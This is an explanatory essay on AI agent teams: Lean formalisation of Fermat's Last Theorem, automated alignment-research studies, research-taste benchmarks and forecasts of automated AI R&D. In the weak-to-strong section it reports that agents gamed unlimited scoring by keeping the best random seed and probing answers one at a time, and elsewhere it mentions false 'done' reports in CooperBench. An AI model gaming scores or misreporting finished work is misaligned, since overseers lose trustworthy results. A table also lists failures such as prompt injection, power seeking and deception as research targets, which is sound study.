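Human teams handle these problems largely through memory and conversation. They meet to find out what is finished, a manager decides what comes next, and a newcomer asks a colleague whether a lemma already exists. The graph can replace most of the meetings and some of the manager's work, and the search can replace asking a colleague. The agents also need much less transactive memory. An agent can use a lemma without knowing who proved it or whether that agent is reliable, because Lean has already checked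 the proof.

Most of the people who credit Prove2Me with the success built it or work for Anthropic, and nobody has run the same model with and without it under equal conditions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own examples. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions used Prove2Me to write 151,000 lines of Lean for a textbook in 13 days. An earlier swarm took a week, about 30,000 agent runs and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. The comparison shows that a large formal proof no longer requires a large team, but the six agents had both newer models and a better platform, so it can't show which mattered more.

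### What the agents checked for each other

Lean can reject a bad proof, but agents can still waste time trying to prove a false statement. In the August run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that a colleague's planned proof relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain series. The colleague checked, agreed and dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem expected to take months.

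Chen et al. report that in another Prove2Me project, an agent proved a colleague's statement false. The colleague added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected statement completed that branch of the proof.

These examples show that agents running on one model can catch each other's mistakes, but not how often they do. Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts from the August run. Review was also easier here than in software. Since agents can't complete a proof of a false statement, a mistake that every reviewer misses wastes time but doesn't get into the final proof.

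The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps. They finished it at 9:40 that evening. Managers of human software projects usually underestimate how long work will take.

Lean also can't check whether a statement means what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of formally proved statements were faithful to the originals. For example, if a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, any claim about that object is true and easy to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem largely avoids this problem because its final statement is one line about whole numbers, and software confirmed that the line matched Mathlib's version. Intermediate statements can safely differ from the textbook if they are strong enough for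 the next step.

### A thousand agents and a database

For the November run, Anthropic took away Prove2Me and the researcher's advice. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 proved lemmas from the August run.

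| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | Git and an SQL database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional advice | None |

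Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access, and Anthropic monitored the agents' actions. The agents also needed separate machines to have enough computing resources. When 100 agents shared one, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Finished proofs went into a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them. The agents used an SQL database, a set of tables that many programs can read and update at the same time, to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Like Git in the compiler project, such a database can settle competing claims to a task, and it can do so without making 1,000 agents wait for one shared file.

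Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Automatic messages reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going. The agents otherwise decided how to organise the work. Their success suggests that a team needs a reliable shared record more than it needs Prove2Me in particular. But the list of 60 statements already served part of the graph's purpose, since it fixed the main steps and their exact wording before the agents started.

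### Why the second run was faster

The first run took eleven days, or 264 hours, so the second was about nine times faster. The second run used at most 28,700 agent-hours, and fewer if some helpers were idle. If the first team had 50 agents, it used at most 13,200 agent-hours, so the second run had 20 times as many agents and used about twice as many agent-hours.

This doesn't measure how much adding agents helps, because the model and the starting material also changed. The second team used a third as many output tokens, which accounts for a factor of about three in the speedup. It also produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. Adding agents normally makes a job take more tokens, so the extra agents probably explain only the faster production. The model may also account for some of that, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and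 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

A threefold increase in output is small for so many more agents. If the first team had 50 agents, each agent in the second run produced less than a sixth as many tokens per hour as one in the first. Many helpers may have been waiting for Lean to check a proof or for the lead to give them work.

The reduction in tokens could come from the newer model, the 60 statements or the 47 lemmas. A single lemma can represent as much work as hundreds of others, so 47 could matter even next to 29,500. The 60 statements would also have shortened the sequential part of the job, because helpers could start on a late milestone without waiting for someone to work out how to state the earlier ones.

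The second proof was a seventh as long as the first, but the team used more than twice as many tokens per line to write it. Perhaps the agents spent more effort looking for short proofs or coordinating. To measure what extra agents add, Anthropic would have to give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and starting material.

### The human project

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, with £1 million of funding over five years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled the August proof and that it checks out. It took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

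Buzzard is formalising a different, more modern proof. He had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s, and the agents went much further than that. But he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. The agents did neither, and most of their code does not yet meet Mathlib's standards. Comparing 11 days with five years therefore exaggerates their advantage. They also benefited from Buzzard's project, whose plan they followed for the first step of the proof.

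Buzzard writes that the agents' work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct. He is excited about it as evidence that AI can formalise thousands of pages of existing mathematics. That ability could make reviewing papers much less painful and expose incomplete arguments. He told Anthropic that such computer-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", since the later parts of this one rest on the earlier parts.

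He also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. The research model had no public price, but at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, six billion would cost $240,000. Agents usually read much more than they write. If these agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, as in Carlini's compiler project, the input would add nearly $700,000 at $8 per million. This is a rough guess, but the two budgets may have been fairly similar.

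### Shared records without a perfect checker

Most engineering teams have nothing as strict as Lean, but they can still use a shared record. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who spent four days using coding agents to build a system that helps an airline decide which flights to cancel and which planes to swap when something goes wrong. They tried it only on a simulated airline.

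The agents kept their plans in the same repository as the code, and each plan referred to numbered sections of the specification. To catch errors early, the engineers told the agents to merge their changes constantly. As a side effect, the agents could see each other's plans and began using them to coordinate. For example, one agent was writing a component to check whether a recovery plan broke any rules, and another needed that component for its search for good recovery plans. When the first agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, the second left that work alone. When the first finished, the second found notes on how it had done the work and could connect the two parts.

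Computer scientists call this kind of shared memory a blackboard, and the idea goes back at least to 1980. Edwards-Alexander doubts that he could reliably prompt agents to do it again. The constant merging also overloaded the automatic build checks, so the engineers had the agents upload their work less often, which ended the regular progress updates. He recommends keeping coordination separate from the code, as Anthropic's November team did by using a database alongside Git.

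A shared record can therefore replace many status meetings and handovers even without a perfect checker. On Prove2Me, "proved" means that Lean has accepted a proof, but in an ordinary plan an agent can mark a task "done" merely because it thinks it has finished. A false report, like those in CooperBench, could then mislead every agent that reads the record, so each entry should include a test that others can rerun and identify the version of the code that passed.

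Requirements also change, unlike a published theorem. Suppose the airline decides on the third day that crews need longer rest between flights. The finished search component may now be wrong even though it still passes its old tests. A dependency graph would help the agents find everything that relied on the old rule, but they would still have to work out what to change.

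## Research done by groups of agents

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had an exact statement to prove, and Lean could check the proof. Researchers often have to decide which question is worth asking, and no automatic check can show that an answer is important. Most ideas also fail, so a research team has to pursue several at once. Suppose a problem has five approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of working. Five researchers who try one each have a 67% chance of solving it (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five choose the same approach, their chance is at most 20%. Copies of one model often make the same choice, so agent teams are at serious risk of duplicating effort this way.

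### Nine agents on one open problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given one of the field's open problems to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The problem is unusually easy to score. A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

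Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two people were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents abused the unlimited scoring by training many versions that differed only in their random starting point and keeping the one that scored highest, or by changing one answer at a time to find out which answers were correct. But the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another of their top methods made no measurable difference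 when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

Wen and colleagues assigned each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction to keep them from all trying the same idea. They also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. The comparison included only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. Giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse. Those ideas were too similar, and many that sounded good failed in practice.

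### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten common kinds of bad behavior in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request when a user disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
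| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
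| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after four others had surveyed the literature. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its explanation to fit them. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, which went on a shared forum and leaderboard along with the code.

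The score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is 0, although the ordinary average is 43%. Agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. This mattered because when a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third.

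Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then did similar work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%, but Anthropic's own training also has to prevent many problems that this test doesn't measure.

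### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead.

But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the best of 150 noisy scores would look better than the best of a few. A human idea also scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities, and its author had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

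In the deception results, the agents' lead depends heavily on whether their best methods are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, whereas the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs. But Anthropic says the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct contest, though it does show that agents can test far more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour per agent for model use, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned.

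### Whether agents need different ideas

The August agents mostly settled on one method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this convergence by giving each of the five agents on a team a different human idea for stopping jailbreaks as a starting point. They compared these teams with others whose agents all started from the same human idea or from none, and ran each kind of team seven times.

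Variety, measured in bits, would be 3 for a team that used all eight known families of method equally and 0 for a team that used only one. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, and teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families. Neither kind of human guidance improved the final score.

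The August result seems to contradict the first study, in which assigned directions helped. The August agents could abandon their starting idea after a fair try, and the leaderboard showed them which method was winning, so they had good reason to switch. The assigned directions in the first study kept the agents on different approaches for longer. The August result is better supported, with seven runs of each kind instead of one, but it comes from a well-studied problem, where the popular method is probably good. Variety should matter most when the popular method is wrong, and neither study tested that case.

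Designers can also require variety directly. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents test a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. This raised the novelty rating of the winning sycophancy method from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

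### Whether sharing findings helps

Agents in both studies shared their findings, but the first study compared only ways of sharing and had no isolated team for comparison. Its agents did best when every finding was copied into their own sandbox, where they could browse, rather than stored in a database they had to search by keyword.

Chen and colleagues tested isolation, but only on sycophancy. Five agents closed 23.3% of the gap in their first 150 attempts with the forum and leaderboard, and 17.1% without them. The forum and leaderboard plausibly helped, but each figure comes from a single run. In another run, agents that had a literature survey but no internet access closed 29.4%, more than those with every resource. Losing internet access is unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size may well be due to chance. The researchers say that repeated runs under the same conditions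 differ by even more.

Anthropic's search for security flaws seems to give much stronger evidence for cooperation. A team of 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. The cooperating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of search and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

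But most of the gap arises because the team could search code that the independent agents could not. The independent agents had to stay in the core code, and when only flaws found there are counted, the team's rate falls to about five per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two rates comparable, but this slightly understates the team's rate, since the 27 million tokens include those it used outside the core code. To measure the value of cooperation, Anthropic would have to let 45 agents without a forum search the same code as the team.

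There may also have been too many flaws for cooperation to matter much. The team found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core code, where it found about 130, then the core code had about 230. This estimate is rough because some flaws are easier to find than others. With that many flaws, agents working separately would rarely find the same ones. A forum should help more once the easy flaws are gone. A cooperating team running on Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found only 41 flaws, so the choice of model also made a large difference.

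### The search for a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

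Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

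The dispute matters more for whether the agents showed judgement than for whether they could work in parallel. If all 950 agents worked throughout, they put in about 20,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent more than two years. A database is also easy to divide among agents. But either people or agents had to decide what kind of pattern to look for and recognise that this one was worth following up. If the agents did this themselves, rather than carrying out a very large search for people who did, they showed some of the judgement that research needs. Outsiders can't tell whether they did without a full record of the instructions and of how the agents chose which leads to follow.

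### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) examined a part of research judgement that is easier to test. It gave models eight machine-learning problems, on topics such as selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always running on Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. At least two of 24 recruited experts also attempted each problem, using the same coding agent. Models and experts each had up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU.

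The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert attempt need to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly because of salaries. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

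The models did not beat the experts at everything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this reflects what people and models can do in 40 hours of computing more than a weakness of models.

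TasteVal also gave the models a clear score to aim for, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so they might have done worse without it too.

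The same study includes a small test of division of labour. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it designed experiments for the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the two-agent version cost almost twice as much. Separating experiment design from coding helps researchers measure judgement, but it didn't improve this model's research.

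### Choosing which project to pursue

Results are much less favorable on a different benchmark with a similar name, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

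People also found the proposals hard to judge. Four researchers scored each group of proposals on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one pair's preferences matched the other pair's only 53% of the time. Afterwards they matched 68% of the time, counting only preferences that researchers felt strongly about. Leaving out the doubtful cases explains some of the rise. But the two pairs never spoke to each other, so the rise can't come just from people giving in to their partners. Discussion probably improved their judgement, partly by exposing mistakes such as misreading a proposal.

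The models had no such discussion. A group of them might do better, but voting alone won't help models that are close to chance. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach 68% by majority vote. Five copies of Fable 5 would gain less, because they would often be wrong about the same proposals.

TasteVal and TASTE can both be right because they test different decisions. In TasteVal, someone has already chosen the problem, and the model soon finds out whether its idea worked. A model that picks a poor experiment loses an hour or two and can try something else. In TASTE, the model must judge a whole project before anyone has started it, and no quick experiment can show whether a new way of detecting deception, for example, will matter in two years. TasteVal also judges models by measured results, while TASTE uses researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

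Other studies find a similar divide. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments based on recent papers and concluded that this is a different ability from proposing new research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse at matching specific approaches. That doesn't prove their ideas were bad, since a good idea may be one nobody else had.

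Even if agents judged projects better, it would still be hard to tell whether their research had succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then trust a new model that isn't safe. The ten failures in the August study were relatively safe to start with because benchmarks for them already existed. Without such benchmarks, adding agents with the same blind spots would produce more research without making its errors easier to find.

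## Counting agents in forecasts of automated research

To forecast how quickly AI could improve itself, forecasters have to estimate how much extra agents would add. A company that has automated its research can run many more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. If a million copies did the work of a million researchers, AI might improve extremely fast, but if most of them repeated each other's ideas or waited for chips, progress might be only a few times faster. Most forecasts therefore convert the number of copies into a smaller number of effective researchers.

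### The parallelisation exponent

The usual conversion is

effective researchers = N^λ,

where λ, the parallelisation exponent, is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the thousandth agent adds as much as the first, and if λ is 0, it adds nothing. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 agents count as about 16 researchers, and at λ = 0.7 they count as about 126. The gap widens as N grows. A million agents count as about 250 researchers at the lower value and 16,000 at the higher one. Forecasters often treat the result as a speed, so that 1,000 agents at λ = 0.4 get as much done as one agent working 16 times as fast.

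The formula comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones and others used it to describe how research drives technological progress. Economists call the loss from adding researchers the "stepping on toes" effect, because people who work at the same time often pursue the same idea. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many robots. But a second research team adds something only if it does something different, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

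*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a version of the equation for AI research:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing available for research, L is the labour of people or agents, and F combines K and L. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and θ sets the scale. In this version, λ applies to labour and computing together, while other forecasters apply it to labour alone. Extra agents can therefore contribute quite different amounts in two forecasts with the same λ.

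A single exponent probably doesn't hold from one agent to 1,000. At λ = 0.4, growing from 100 researchers to 1,000 makes research 2.5 times faster, which sounds reasonable. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers achieve no more than one researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which seems far too little. Amdahl's law also gives an exponent that falls as teams grow. If 95% of a job can be done in parallel, the exponent is at most 0.80 for 16 workers and 0.43 for 1,000.

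### How the main forecasts count copies

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a newer model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It adds up the coding labour of people and agents and raises the total to a power of about 0.5, so 1,000 times as much coding labour counts as about 32 times as much. It then combines this with the computing available for experiments and multiplies the result by research taste. The model averages taste across researchers, so a thousand copies of an agent with good judgement choose experiments no better than one copy does.

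Extra coding agents therefore matter less and less in this model as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually come from improving taste. The forecasters say that they based some parameter values on data and guessed the others intuitively. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train new models and raised one forecaster's estimate of how quickly taste improves, but it listed no change to λ. The update also gives a median 32-fold increase in coding labour at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. With an exponent of 0.5, that would increase coding speed 5.7-fold.

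Davidson and Houlden (2025) set out the best-known alternative in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. They set λ at 0.6 and give labour and computing equal weight, so labour has an exponent of 0.5. The two changes then have different effects on the pace of software progress:

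- Thirty times as many researchers multiply it by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8.
- Thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. Speed is worth more than numbers because one fast researcher can't duplicate a colleague's work. After also considering surveys and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

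They write that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, but they also consider it less important than a number they call r. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. In their model,

r = λ × α / β,

where α is the exponent on labour and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Their median values give 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 1.2. They estimate r largely from the record of human research, so it already includes whatever penalty applies to people. But suppose copies have a λ of 0.4 and the other two values stay the same. Then r is 0.8, and progress slows down after the initial jump instead of accelerating. The break-even value of λ is 0.5, well within the range that forecasters consider plausible.

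METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an eight-parameter forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In it, Thomas Kwa models the speed of research as labour raised to one power multiplied by computing raised to another. The labour exponent covers every reason extra labour might help less, and his ranges put it between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI automates 99% of research tasks, people can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining task, but with computing unchanged, research would go only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He finds that labour's share has little effect on the date of 99% automation because he expects both labour and computing to grow quickly.

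An older model, Davidson's takeoff model from 2023, was more sensitive to the exponent. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that when a user lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1, full automation came five years later with the best-guess settings and two years later with the aggressive ones.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy from the research institute Epoch AI, also uses a growth framework in which research improves both software and hardware. Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, now argues that such frameworks are flawed because they all imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even if λ is small. But no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

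Trammell therefore replaces the fixed exponent with a ceiling. In this model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Software for running agent teams is one such technology. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves no faster than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

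The table shows what each approach implies for a company that gets 1,000 times as much research labour from extra agents but no additional computing power for experiments.

| Forecast | What the exponent applies to | Value | Effect of 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Coding labour | About 0.5 | 32 times the effective coding labour, but a smaller gain in research |
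| Davidson and Houlden | All research labour, after allowing for computing | 0.3 (range 0.15–0.6) | Research 8 times as fast (range 3–63) |
| METR | All research labour | About 0.1–0.35 | Research 2–11 times as fast |
| Trammell | No fixed exponent | A ceiling that rises with better tools | Nothing beyond the ceiling |

### The slow-corporation argument

Greenblatt and Lifland avoid estimating most of these numbers in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They ask how much an AI company would lose with a smaller, slower staff, then use the answer to judge how much it would gain with a larger, faster one. All three of their imaginary companies have the same total computing power.

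| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | A normal mix | All world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects automation to help little has to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why today's companies happen to be exactly at the point where extra labour stops being useful.

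The argument allows for steeply diminishing returns to adding staff. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland treat these two differences as equal in effect, which amounts to an exponent of 0.7 for the first (5^0.7 is 3.1) and 0.3 for the second (50^0.3 is 3.2). AutomatedCorp's extra staff are therefore worth about as much as a threefold increase in speed, on top of its 50-fold increase in speed. Most of the case for a large speed-up would survive even if the extra copies were worthless, so the argument gives little support for running huge numbers of agents.

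The two steps may also be unequal in other ways. People lose a lot of time starting and switching tasks, so they may get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who may matter most, whereas AutomatedCorp only brings everyone else up to their level. Labour and computing may also have a natural balance, just as a farm with a hundredth of its water would grow much less wheat, but one with 100 times as much would hardly grow more.

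Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's balance is special, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could argue that thinking any faster would not help them, and we would presumably tell them they were wrong. The comparison is a good reply to someone who merely assumes that we are near a limit, but it is weaker against a specific limit, such as an experiment that takes a month however fast its designer thinks. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that developers have solved the problem of copies thinking too much alike, which is one of the main reasons to doubt the value of extra copies.

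### What goes into the exponent

Estimates of λ for people combine several losses, and some of them don't apply to copies.

Copies could well duplicate more work than human researchers do, because they tend to make the same choices, as the agents in Anthropic's game experiment did. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make copies more varied than human teams, because a model is far easier to retrain than a person. Until then, forecasts that use a human λ may underestimate how much work copies duplicate.

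Communication should take less effort for AI agents than for people, because a new copy can start with everything an existing one has read. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many agents can work together usefully. How much of that increase a company gets depends on its harness, the software that runs its agents. Because they shared one locked file, twenty of Cursor's agents did only the work of two or three, which implies an exponent between 0.23 and 0.37. Cursor's later design could run about 2,000 agents, so an exponent measured with one harness may be badly wrong for another.

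Copies also don't get worse as a company adds more of them. When a field grows quickly, it has to hire less able people, which lowers the λ that economists measure. Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 and gets four times as much done, so λ appears to be 0.6. If the average researcher is also a fifth less productive than before, 1,000 researchers of the original quality would have got five times as much done, and λ would be 0.7. Rapid hiring also raises salaries, so ten times the budget buys less than ten times the staff. In estimates based on spending, the shortfall looks like a loss from working in parallel.

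Scarce equipment limits AI copies as much as it limits people. If ten researchers already share one machine, an eleventh will mostly wait, and the same is true of agents that share a fixed set of chips. A forecaster can easily count this part of λ twice, by estimating λ from human laboratories that were short of equipment and then adding a separate penalty for scarce computing.

Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available, because each step in a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each run. The wait is the same for AI copies and people, but agents that think quickly spend a larger share of their time waiting.

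These differences could make λ higher or lower for copies than for people. Copies' steady quality and shared records raise it, and their similarity lowers it. Forecasters who apply a human value of λ to copies assume that these effects roughly cancel out.

### Whether experiments cap the gains

If a company can run only 100 large experiments a month, a million agents can argue about which ones to run but can't run any more of them. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing. Economists describe this with a function such as

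research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is computing and L is labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The equal weights are only for illustration. When ρ is 0, the function becomes the square root of K × L, and more labour always helps. When ρ is negative, research can never exceed a certain level without more computing. The table shows how much faster research goes when labour grows and computing stays fixed, before any penalty for working in parallel.

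| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |
| −0.15 | 13 times | About 100 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

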